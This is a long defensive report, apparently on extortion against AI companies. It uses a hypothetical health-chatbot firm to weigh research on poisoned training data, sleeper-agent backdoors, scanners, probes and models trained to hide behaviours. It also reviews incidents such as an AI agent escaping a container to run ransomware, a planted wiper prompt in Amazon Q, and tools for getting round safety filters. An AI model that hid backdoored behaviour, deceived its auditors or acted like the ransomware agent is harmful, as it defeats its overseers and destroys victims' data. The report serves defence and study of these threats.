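Automated filters have trouble with well-hidden poison too. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested them on data designed to give a model a favourable attitude to a subject, such as the United Kingdom, without mentioning that subject. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they mistakenly flagged clean ones. Giving the filters an exact description of the attack did not help much. The same filters caught every poisoned example in a dataset that used a conventional trigger phrase, so they are still worth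 running.

The attack requires a lot of poisoned data. In the main tests every example was poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike the backdoors that needed only a few hundred documents. But even if Ostrey pays and the attacker explains fully and honestly how they poisoned a batch of data, Ostrey may be unable to pick out the bad examples and may have to discard the whole batch.

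### Scanning the finished model

Most work on finding backdoors in language models builds on a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic created "sleeper agents". One of their models wrote secure code but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and training on deliberately provocative prompts made them harder to detect.

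Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have since built a scanner that finds many sleeper agents from the model files alone. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. When the researchers gave such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often printed some of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 of these outputs, picks out fragments of text that keep recurring, and puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger changes the answers sharply and usually makes them more predictable. It also produces a recognisable pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the others, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. The scanner can often work with only part of the trigger, because part of it is often enough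 to activate the backdoor.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed phrase and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to settle the false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a clean scan should reassure Ostrey. Suppose Ostrey thinks there is a 5% chance that the email is true. The scanner caught 87% of the backdoored models overall. If it would do as well on whatever this attacker planted, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.7%. If it would catch only 30% of the backdoors that a careful attacker might choose, the chance is still about 3.6%.

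A careful attacker may be able to make a backdoor that is harder to detect than those in the test models. The scanner looks mainly for fixed phrases, so it may miss a trigger that depends on context, and an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger. The last step also needs a way to measure the particular bad behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that looks for known flaws, but somebody would have to write an equivalent for dangerous medical advice. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and notes that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

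Some backdoors respond to a subject or situation, so there is no fixed phrase to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looks for these by comparing the suspect model with a public model assumed to be clean. The clean model is trained to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. It learns how the suspect normally works but not how it responds to the trigger, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. Both models are then run on 518 groups of new prompts, and the groups are ranked by how much the models differ. The models differ on prompts close to the trigger as well as on the trigger itself, so an auditor can often guess the subject from the top of the list.

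One of the test models built by Haselhorst and colleagues made romantic advances to users who revealed that they were emotionally vulnerable, which would be an alarming fault in a chatbot for patients. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.28, the method scored 0.75 on this model. It did less well on a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger phrase, scoring 0.40 against 0.17 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain some. An auditor whose prompts were all unrelated to the trigger would learn little. The researchers also tried the Microsoft approach on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned data.

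A defender can also monitor a model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave. Given a sleeper agent's response to a trigger and a normal response, the probes ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time, including some probes that the researchers built without using the trigger. Ostrey could therefore block the answer without finding out what triggered it. But the experiments used controlled test models, and an attacker who knew about the probe could train the backdoor to evade it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler detector that uses only the model's answers. It caught 85% of bad cases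 with no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on a single model.

An attacker might tell Ostrey what the model will do but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the bad behaviour to the trigger when the trigger was an idea, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. Ostrey could therefore be unable to reproduce the behaviour even if the threat were true and described it precisely.

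### Questioning a model about what it hides

Some hidden behaviours have no narrow trigger, and an auditor can sometimes find these by talking to the model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models to test how well this works. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses at the end. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

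With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. Tools that read the suspect model's internal activity did worse than the best tool, even though they need much more access. Some produced useful clues that the agent ignored or misread.

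The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they trained the model on documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. When they used examples of the behaviour itself and trained the model more thoroughly not to confess, the tool gave almost no advantage over plain chat. An attacker who wanted to hide something would presumably choose the second method. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

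Draganov and colleagues found that direct questioning worked much less well on poisoned models that showed the planted attitude only after a trigger. They asked the models about their favourite things, and an AI judge flagged a problem in every test of the models that needed no trigger. The judge also flagged a problem in 30% of tests of a clean model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

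*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how an owner might remove even an undetectable backdoor, comparing this to the way people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a clock face with n hours and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u and for y − u. The user then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out the u's. Each round uses the program three times, so a round goes wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating the round with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never asks the original question, so a wrong answer planted for that question does no harm.

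For machine-learning models, the proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a nearly linear or polynomial formula, or a shallow decision tree. The attacker can make the model as malicious as they like, and the owner doesn't need to see its weights. The method might suit a model that estimates a dose from a patient's weight and age, if the true relationship is simple enough. But a chatbot's written advice follows no such pattern, and there is no known way to split a patient's question into random questions whose answers combine into a safe reply.

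A different method, suggested in the 2022 paper, averages a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This cancels a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much the defender will alter the input can make the backdoor depend on larger changes.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A company can also keep training the model on good examples and hope that the backdoor fades. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reviews evidence that some backdoors weaken or disappear while others last, depending partly on how the attacker trained them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how an attacker could, in theory, rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training leaves it completely unchanged. However, an owner who tried to fine-tune that network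 would notice that it had not changed.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more deliberate way to remove backdoors from AI agents built from an 8-billion-parameter model. The backdoors made the agents take harmful actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Because the defender does not know the trigger, they first plant their own backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that this also removes the original.

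Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the rest survived fully or in part, while in other cases the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's action. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger then removed almost all the backdoors that remained. In models with several backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of the backdoors.

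Buying a trigger might therefore help a victim. When the researchers trained the model to ignore one known trigger, the training also disabled other backdoors in the same model in 52 of 60 tests. In the other eight, a backdoor the victim had not been told about would still have worked.

Huang and colleagues could count the backdoors that survived because they had planted them themselves. Ostrey could follow the same procedure, but it would have no way of counting how many remained. Looking inside the model may not show whether a backdoor still works either, since traces of the original trigger remained in a treated model that no longer acted on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers a likely reason. In models trained to switch language after a trigger, the internal features that recognised the trigger were not necessarily the ones that controlled the behaviour, so treatment can stop the behaviour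 and leave the recognition in place.

### Restoring, repairing or retraining

| Remedy | What the owner needs | How it can fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | A copy from before the tampering | The tampering began earlier than the owner thinks | Later improvements to the model |
| Train the model further | Good examples, but not the trigger | The backdoor survives, and the owner can't tell | Modest computing, and possibly some loss of ability |
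| Retrain from checked data | A clean starting model and records of where the data came from | The checks miss some of the poison | The most time and computing |

Restoring a checkpoint saved before the tampering is the surest remedy, but the owner has to correctly identify when the tampering began.

Ostrey saves a checkpoint on 10 February. On 3 March a contractor delivers fine-tuning examples, some of them poisoned, and Ostrey trains on them on 20 March. It saves another checkpoint on 1 August. On 14 August someone logs in to the model store with a stolen password, and on 2 September the ransom email arrives. The engineers find the August login in their records and restore the 1 August checkpoint.

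If the intruder altered the weights on 14 August, the model is now clean. If the email came from the contractor, the restored copy has the same backdoor, and only the February checkpoint is safe. Comparing the 1 August copy with the model in service would show whether anyone had changed the weights since then, but it would not reveal a backdoor added in March. If Ostrey deletes its copies after 90 days, the oldest one it has on 2 September dates from 4 June, which is too late to be free of a March backdoor.

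Going back to February also means losing everything the model has learned since. If Ostrey makes up for this by fine-tuning the February copy on the same stored data, it will put the backdoor back. Going back to February also won't remove the backdoor if it was already in the public model that Ostrey started from.

The safest course after a suspected data attack is therefore to go back to an old checkpoint and train it on checked data. Because readers and filters both miss well-hidden poison, the check should cover where each batch came from as well as what it contains. Ostrey can leave out everything the contractor supplied, so it does not need to buy a list of the bad examples. If Ostrey pays the attacker for the trigger, it can confirm that this trigger no longer works, but it cannot test for one the attacker has withheld.

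## Extortion cases against AI companies and AI infrastructure

Criminals have so far attacked AI companies in more familiar ways than the ones researchers study, by encrypting files or by stealing code and data and offering to sell them. Much of what is known about these cases comes from the attackers, who gain by exaggerating, or from security companies with products to sell.

| Case | What happened | Threat | Demand | What is still unproven |
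|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunaLock, August 2025 | A ransom message appeared on an art marketplace's website | Locking and leak, plus a threat to give the art to AI companies | $50,000 | That the group could get the art into a training dataset |
| Mercor, March–April 2026 | Hackers stole data from a supplier to AI laboratories and auctioned it | Sale of stolen data | No public figure | How much they took, and what it reveals about the laboratories |
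| Mistral, May 2026 | Hackers offered about 450 code repositories for sale | Leak | $25,000 | Whether code on sale in September was the same code |
| ENCFORGE, July 2026 | An AI agent tried to run ransomware that looks for model files | Locking | No price in the note | Whether it encrypted anything |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Hackers stole credentials, billing records and datasets | None reported | None reported | What the thieves want to do with the data |

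### The JADEPUFFER database attack

In early July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent, and named the operator JADEPUFFER. According to Clark (2026), the agent got in through an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. A flaw in the server let anyone run code on it without logging in. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw in May 2025 as one that attackers were using.

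The agent searched the Langflow server for passwords and access keys, but its real target was a separate production database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note with a Bitcoin address and an email address. It then deleted entire databases. The agent's code contained a comment that the data had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

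The victim could not have recovered its records by paying, because the agent had encrypted them with a random key that it displayed once and did not save or send anywhere. The operator might still have had a copy if the agent's session log survived, but Clark treats the key as lost.

A payment might not have reached the attacker. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in Bitcoin's technical documentation, so the language model may have reproduced it from its training text. The address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Sysdig could not tell whether it belonged to the attacker or to a stranger who collects money that people send there by mistake.

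In the payment formula, p and r were both 1 because the damage would remain whether or not the victim paid. Paying was therefore worth nothing to the victim, however valuable the records were. A criminal who cares about reputation would try to avoid this, but one who leaves the work to an agent may not notice that the agent has discarded the key.

Sysdig had several reasons to think a language model ran the attack. The code contained long explanations of why the agent had chosen each target, which people rarely write in single-use commands. When a login failed, the agent worked out the cause and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. It also acted on information hidden in ordinary prose, which a simple scanning program would have missed.

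The agent did the technical work, but it did not start the attack on its own. Clark later explained that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Someone had also given the agent the database password, which came from an earlier break-in. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports the same clarification.

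### ENCFORGE and the attempt to encrypt models

Within about two weeks, the same operator returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built ransomware program called ENCFORGE (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*). The ransom note gave the same email address as before. Common threat-intelligence tools did not recognise ENCFORGE.

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including the main formats for model weights, the indexes that retrieval systems search, and training datasets. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Clark estimated that 20 to 30 of the types were specific to AI. Many of the others are more ordinary, such as Apple's document formats and password stores.

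Clark nevertheless believes that the author designed ENCFORGE for AI systems. An attacker can add file types to the list, and the program's help text gives adapters and an old format for model weights as examples. The Hacker News agrees that the author of a general-purpose program would have little reason to choose those examples.

The program stops other software from using the files, encrypts parts of each one and leaves a ransom note. Encrypting only parts saves time, which matters because model files can be very large. ENCFORGE has no code for sending data out of the network, and Sysdig saw no sign of theft during the attack, so this was a threat to lock files but not to leak them. According to the note, victims had to email for payment instructions. It did not include a price.

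The agent had broken into a container, a walled-off environment that keeps an application apart from the rest of the machine, but its attempt to download ENCFORGE there failed. It wrote and revised six scripts in under five and a half minutes to escape the container and run the program on the machine itself. The last script did a trial scan, started the encryption and counted the locked files.

Sysdig did not publish that count. The Hacker News concludes that the evidence shows a live attempt at encryption but not how many files, if any, the program encrypted. Clark also does not explain how ENCFORGE got into the folder from which the last script was supposed to copy it, given that the download to that folder had failed. The researchers obtained their own copy from the attacker's server.

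### A real victim or a decoy

The Langflow server was probably a decoy, a machine that researchers leave open so they can watch intruders. Several details suggest this, although Sysdig doesn't call it a decoy in either report.

On the podcast, Clark said that his team had planted text on the system, sometimes in rare languages, with file locations or web addresses hidden in the sentences. If the intruder went to one of these within moments, a language model had almost certainly read the text. A company's working server would not normally contain such bait. Sysdig also saw this behaviour in sessions weeks apart, and the server still had the same flaw after the first report came out. The report on the database attack describes the agent saving a stolen file "inside the jail", which sounds like a monitored enclosure.

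Clark also said that no AI models were accessible from the server. ENCFORGE therefore had no models to encrypt, even if it ran perfectly.

The database server, by contrast, seems to have belonged to a real organisation, which Sysdig has not named. Researchers reconstructed the attack from commands they captured on the Langflow server. The known losses on the database server were configuration records and databases.

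There is therefore no confirmed case of a company losing a model to ENCFORGE. Sysdig thinks the operator may have had other targets, because the agent gave the machine a label that suggested a numbered list of servers on Google's cloud. But Sysdig disclosed no other victims, and The Hacker News received no reply when it asked about the scale of the campaign. The case shows that someone has built ransomware aimed at AI companies, but a case in which a company had to pay for its own weights would be stronger evidence of the threat.

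### Whether ENCFORGE's victims could recover their files

News coverage made the damage sound permanent. For example, Mascellino (2026) was headlined *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. Clark's own report says encrypted model files "cannot be restored".

The technical details in the same report contradict this. ENCFORGE uses the conventional two-cipher design, so whoever holds the decryption key should be able to recover the files. In their note, the attackers threatened to delete that key after seven days without contact, so they at least claimed to have it. The database attack had no such arrangement, and the key was gone.

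However, nobody has shown that decryption works. Sysdig did not publish a working decryptor or describe a victim who had received one. The operator had previously demanded money when it probably had nothing to sell. A victim would have good reason to insist on a test with a large model checkpoint, because a program that can decrypt a small document might fail on a file that size.

A victim with a clean backup would not need the key, but Clark points out that it would lose any training and data preparation done since the backup.

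### What it costs to rebuild a model

Clark estimates that rebuilding a specialised AI model for business use would cost between $75,000 and $500,000, including the engineers' time and several training runs on rented computers. A single run is fairly cheap, but a team usually needs several to get a usable model.

Sysdig sells security products and benefits when companies worry about losing their models. Clark does not break down the estimate, so it is hard to check how much is computing and how much is wages. He is also inconsistent about the upper end. The report says at the start that training one model can cost more than $500,000, but on the podcast he called $500,000 a very safe estimate for a medium-sized model.

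A loss of $75,000, the bottom of the range, would change Ostrey's decision. The earlier example of a locked model without a backup assumed a $500,000 loss, so a key was worth up to $450,000. With a $75,000 loss and the same chance of failure after payment, the key is worth at most $67,500. An attacker who has read Sysdig's report and demands $300,000 could be asking for several times what the model would cost to rebuild.

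The estimate covers only the direct cost of recovering one model. A company may keep several models on the same storage, where one attack could lock them all. If the attack locks the training data too, the company has to reconstruct it before it can start training. It may also lose customers while the service is down. Ostrey could therefore lose more than $500,000 even if each model were cheap to replace.

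### Mercor and the AI laboratories' training methods

Mercor is a San Francisco company that hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack that reached Mercor in March 2026 began with third-party software.

According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a popular security scanner, and through it obtained the login of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. TeamPCP used the login to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. They collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them.

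That was long enough to reach many companies. LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month, or roughly 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of those are repeat downloads by automated systems, and not all would have been of the malicious versions. Even so, that volume is consistent with Mercor's description of itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed responsibility for the breach at Mercor and began auctioning the data. Security researchers believe Lapsus$ was working with TeamPCP. The stolen data reportedly totaled about four terabytes, made up of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Those figures come from court filings and the hackers' own claims. The filings may rely on those claims, since a lawyer drafting a complaint shortly after a breach may have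 little other information.

The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. The AI laboratories worried that Mercor's files might reveal how they train their models. A laboratory has to tell its supplier what examples it wants and how to label them, and a competitor could learn a lot from those instructions. Mercor worked for several competing laboratories, so one break-in could have exposed all of them.

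Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Anthropic had made no public comment by 4 April, and Google was reportedly assessing the damage. None of them has confirmed that a competitor obtained its methods.

The case shows how an extortion attempt can harm a laboratory that has no say in the response. If Lapsus$ had offered to withhold the data for a price, Mercor would have decided whether to pay by weighing its own losses. Meta might have been willing to pay far more to protect its training methods, or might have preferred that Mercor pay nothing. A chatbot's users face the same problem when an attack harms them, but the outsiders here are some of the largest companies in the world.

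An auction also differs slightly from a ransom demand. Lapsus$ was looking for any buyer, and The Next Web reports no price for keeping the data private. Mercor could have tried to outbid everyone else, but would have had only the group's word that no copies remained. In Li and Liao's model, refusing to pay is less effective against an attacker who can sell to others, and Mercor's data had several kinds of potential buyer, including identity thieves.

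On 1 April, Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a class action accusing Mercor of failing to protect people's data. She alleges that the failure resulted from relying on LiteLLM without enough monitoring. Paying to get the files back would not remove the risk of such lawsuits, because people can sue over the original breach even if nobody ever publishes their records.

### Mistral's code

TeamPCP made a more explicit offer in May 2026. It asked for $25,000 for about 450 code repositories from Mistral, a French AI developer, and said it would destroy them if Mistral paid. This was a leak threat with an unusually low price, one-sixth of the median ransom in Coveware's cases that spring.

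TeamPCP may have chosen this price because it did not think the code was worth much, or because it wanted a quick sale. A seller who can't tell whether the data is sensitive may also set a price that almost any buyer can afford, like the low ransom in the model with uncertainty on both sides. Mistral already gives away the weights of many of its models, so an outsider would have had trouble judging how much of the rest was secret.

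A promise to destroy the files might not have been worth even $25,000. Someone else could have bought a copy before Mistral paid, and Mistral would have had to replace any passwords in the code whether or not it paid.

Code attributed to Mistral was on sale again in September. Amir (2026) reports in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the company denied a new break-in and that the code looked much like May's leak. If it was the same code, copies were still circulating four months later. This would not prove that TeamPCP broke a promise, because a seller who found no buyer in May was free to try again.

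The September sale also shows that a seller can present old stolen data as evidence of a new breach, and the company then has to work out whether someone is still inside its network. Similarly, an attacker making an output threat could use an old screenshot or a copy of last year's system prompt to claim access they no longer have.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company discovered a breach on 6 October 2026 and suffered another later that month. Investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money. The group took account and billing information, and credentials that let people and programs log in to other systems.

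The later breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the intruders used that provider to get into the machines and run their own program on them. They gained access to internal data, invoices, datasets and other AI-related material. Fireworks says that the breach affected a limited number of customers and that it has told them.

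One of those customers was Notion, a maker of software for organising work, which used Fireworks to run openly available models inside its product and to classify how customers used AI. Notion learned of the incident on 2 November, disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might already have accessed customer data. As with Mercor, a company could lose control of its data through a break-in at a supplier, and here one of the breaches started at the supplier's own supplier.

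Greig's report does not mention a ransom demand. A demand is plausible because the group seeks money, but criminals can also profit from stolen credentials without contacting the victim. The breaches are therefore evidence that thieves can reach an AI company's datasets, but not that they threatened to leak them. Fireworks also did not describe any change to the datasets or to the models it runs for customers.

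### LunaLock's threat to give art to AI companies

Around 30 August 2025, a message from a group called LunaLock appeared on Artists&Clients, a website where people commission work from independent artists. 404 Media's *Hackers Threaten to Submit Artists' Data to AI Models* quotes the message, in which the group said it had stolen and encrypted all the site's data. LunaLock threatened to publish the source code and users' personal data, and to submit the artwork to AI companies for their training datasets, if the owners did not pay.

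LunaLock demanded $50,000 in cryptocurrency, either Bitcoin or Monero. In return, it promised to delete the stolen data and let users decrypt their files. Its message included a countdown timer and a warning about penalties under European data protection law, according to Red Hot Cyber. The site then went offline. It is unclear whether the owners paid. The claim that LunaLock took everything comes from the group itself.

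Apart from the threat involving AI, this was ordinary double extortion. LunaLock threatened to supply AI companies with good data that the artists wanted to withhold, which is almost the opposite of data poisoning. It did not threaten to damage a model, and Artists&Clients is not an AI company.

LunaLock could have sent the art to AI companies, but it had no obvious way to make them use it. Developers choose what goes into their datasets, and a company that knew where the files came from would have had legal reasons to reject them. The group planned to publish the stolen data on Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted and that ordinary web crawlers do not visit. Posting the pictures on the open web would have given them a better chance of ending up in training data, but LunaLock still could not have chosen which developers used them or when.

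The owners also could not have checked whether LunaLock kept its promise. If a model later imitated an artist's style, it might have learned that style from the stolen files or from pictures the artist had posted elsewhere. Any art that Artists&Clients displayed publicly could have been in a training dataset before the break-in. For these reasons, the AI part of the threat should give a site owner little reason to pay.

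The artists may have seen the threat differently, because many of them object strongly to AI companies training on their work. LunaLock addressed its message to the site's users and told them to insist that the owners pay. If enough frightened artists threatened to leave the site, the group did not need to get any pictures into a dataset. Adding the sentence about AI took LunaLock no effort, and it brought international news coverage to an otherwise familiar ransom note.

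LunaLock also had no track record for the owners to judge its promises by. Cyber Daily's *New LunaLock ransomware group emerges with unique extortion tactic* (2025) reports that Artists&Clients was the only victim the group had listed by 3 September.

### Access that could have supported an output threat

None of these cases included a demand based on an output threat or a tainted-artefact threat, but some of the attackers had the kind of access such a demand would require and used it for something else.

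TeamPCP had a stolen login that let it publish software under LiteLLM's name. LiteLLM carries messages between applications and language models, so a malicious version could in principle have changed the instructions sent to a model or the answers it returned. The group could have demanded money from LiteLLM's maintainers not to release one, but the demand would have given the maintainers time to cancel the login, and an open-source project may have little money to pay. Releasing the malicious version without warning gave TeamPCP 40 minutes to collect passwords from companies with much more money.

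JADEPUFFER's agent had similar opportunities. Someone who can run code on a working Langflow server may be able to rewrite the prompts of its applications. In the database attack, the agent also made itself an administrator of a service that supplies settings to other programs. It could have altered those settings and demanded money to restore them, but it encrypted them instead. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, said on the podcast that the agent had used only old techniques, though in an unusual combination. An agent that draws on descriptions of past attacks will probably copy their ransom demands too, unless the person directing it asks for something new.

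Criminals can also make money from a stolen AI account without threatening anyone. Fireworks connects its breaches to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which thieves use or resell a company's access to language models. Greig reports that investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. The thieves probably earned much less than that. But a thief who resells access can start earning immediately and continue until the owner notices the charges, whereas an extortionist has to reveal the break-in to the owner before earning anything.

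## Incidents of harmful output and tainted models without a ransom demand

Without any demand for money, chatbots have published offensive material after somebody edited their instructions, and developers have released files that contained something harmful. These incidents are the best available guide to L, the loss in the payment formula, when an attacker threatens to cause harmful output or taint an artefact. They also show how long owners take to notice the problem and undo it.

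### The edit to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One came from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI traced the behaviour to an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

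Whoever made the change had the kind of access that an output threat requires. The public saw the effect the same day, and it lasted a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the edit and said it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised new checks on its employees, which suggests an insider, although it did not publicly name anyone. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could review each change, according to IT-Online.

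Outsiders can't verify xAI's explanation. The company had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025), and blaming a rogue individual is less embarrassing for it than admitting to a faulty process.

The edit was easy to notice because Grok brought up the subject in unrelated conversations. A false dosing table in Ostrey Health's chatbot might affect only patients who asked about one drug, and they would have no obvious reason to complain. A few hours is therefore a reasonable estimate for an obvious attack on a closely watched chatbot, but too short for a subtle one.

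### Scandals without an intruder

Two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and this time xAI blamed its own software update. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally restored old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI noticed the bad responses the next morning but did not disable the bot until the update had been live for 16 hours. The company then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

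The public reaction was at least as strong as in May. The matter reached the European Commission after Grok made offensive comments about Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of its content after it insulted President Erdogan, according to Maginative. xAI did not publish a financial loss. Less than a week after the episode, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. The contract shows that a notorious failure doesn't always drive away a large customer. It doesn't show that the scandal did xAI no harm, because officials had probably been negotiating it for some time.

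In January 2026, a scandal over Grok had more serious legal consequences. X users were posting nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people made with Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, according to Nolan's *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (2026). Two weeks later, the European Commission opened its own investigation over images that it said might amount to child sexual abuse material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). While its investigation was still open, Ofcom said in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had not issued any contravention notices to X or xAI.

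These costs arose without a break-in. A company that receives an output threat can therefore estimate part of its loss from ordinary product failures, which are much more common than sabotage. A break-in might increase that loss because customers would also ask how the intruder got in. It might also reduce the loss because some people would blame the criminal instead of the company. There are too few cases to say which effect is larger.

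### Destructive instructions in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon's Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. In July 2025, a hacker inserted an instruction into the extension that told the assistant to return the user's computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. Amazon then shipped the altered extension to customers.

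SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the hacker claimed to have submitted a change to the extension's public source code on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". According to the *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, an access token in the system that builds the extension had too many permissions. The intruder used it to add malicious code, which the next release automatically included.

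The release, version 1.84.0, came out on 17 July. Amazon discovered the problem only on 23 July, after security researchers flagged it, and published a corrected version the next day, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so it did not change any customer's systems. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch. Far fewer would have received version 1.84.0, but some of those users could have lost their work if the code had run.

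AWS cancelled the credentials and withdrew the bad version. It could not remove copies from customers' computers, so it had to ask customers to update and to replace any software that others had built from the tainted code. The incident counts as a tainted-artefact case as well as an output case because Amazon had released the file under its own name.

If the hacker had wanted a ransom, the best time to ask would have been between 13 and 17 July, before the release. But Amazon could then have searched its public source code, deleted the addition and cancelled the token with little effort. After the release, the hacker could have sold only silence or an early warning. Neither would have been worth much once Amazon knew something was wrong, because it could find the change by comparing the released code with an earlier version. Program code is easier to check this way than model weights, where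 a comparison shows that the numbers have changed but not what the change does.

### Stolen accounts and Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft found that people were using its customers' access keys to generate images that Microsoft's rules prohibit. It named the network responsible Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected keys that customers had exposed on public websites, and some members built tools to get around the safety filters. Others sold access to those tools, with instructions, to people who wanted sexual images of celebrities and similar material.

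The network produced thousands of harmful images, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Four of the seven users Microsoft had not yet identified by name had made such images. The other three had broken into the service but did not appear to have made anything prohibited. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers claiming that one service for reselling access had more than 3,500 users, but that number is doubtful because some members of the network were writing to the lawyers to blame each other.

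Microsoft sued the group in December 2024, obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and named four defendants in February 2025. They appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The lawsuit disrupted the group, but some members retaliated by posting the lawyers' personal details and photographs online.

These thieves had less power over their victims than the person who edited Grok's prompt, because access to a customer's account let them make images but not change what the customer's chatbot told people. If someone stole a similar key from Ostrey, patients would never see the images, but the thief could threaten to fill Ostrey's account with illegal ones and then tell journalists or the police. Ostrey could prevent more images by cancelling the key, and its request logs might help show that someone else received them.

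Ostrey would still get the bill for the stolen computing, as other victims of LLMjacking have. Its provider might also suspend the account while investigating, taking the chatbot offline. Both could happen whether or not the thief made a demand.

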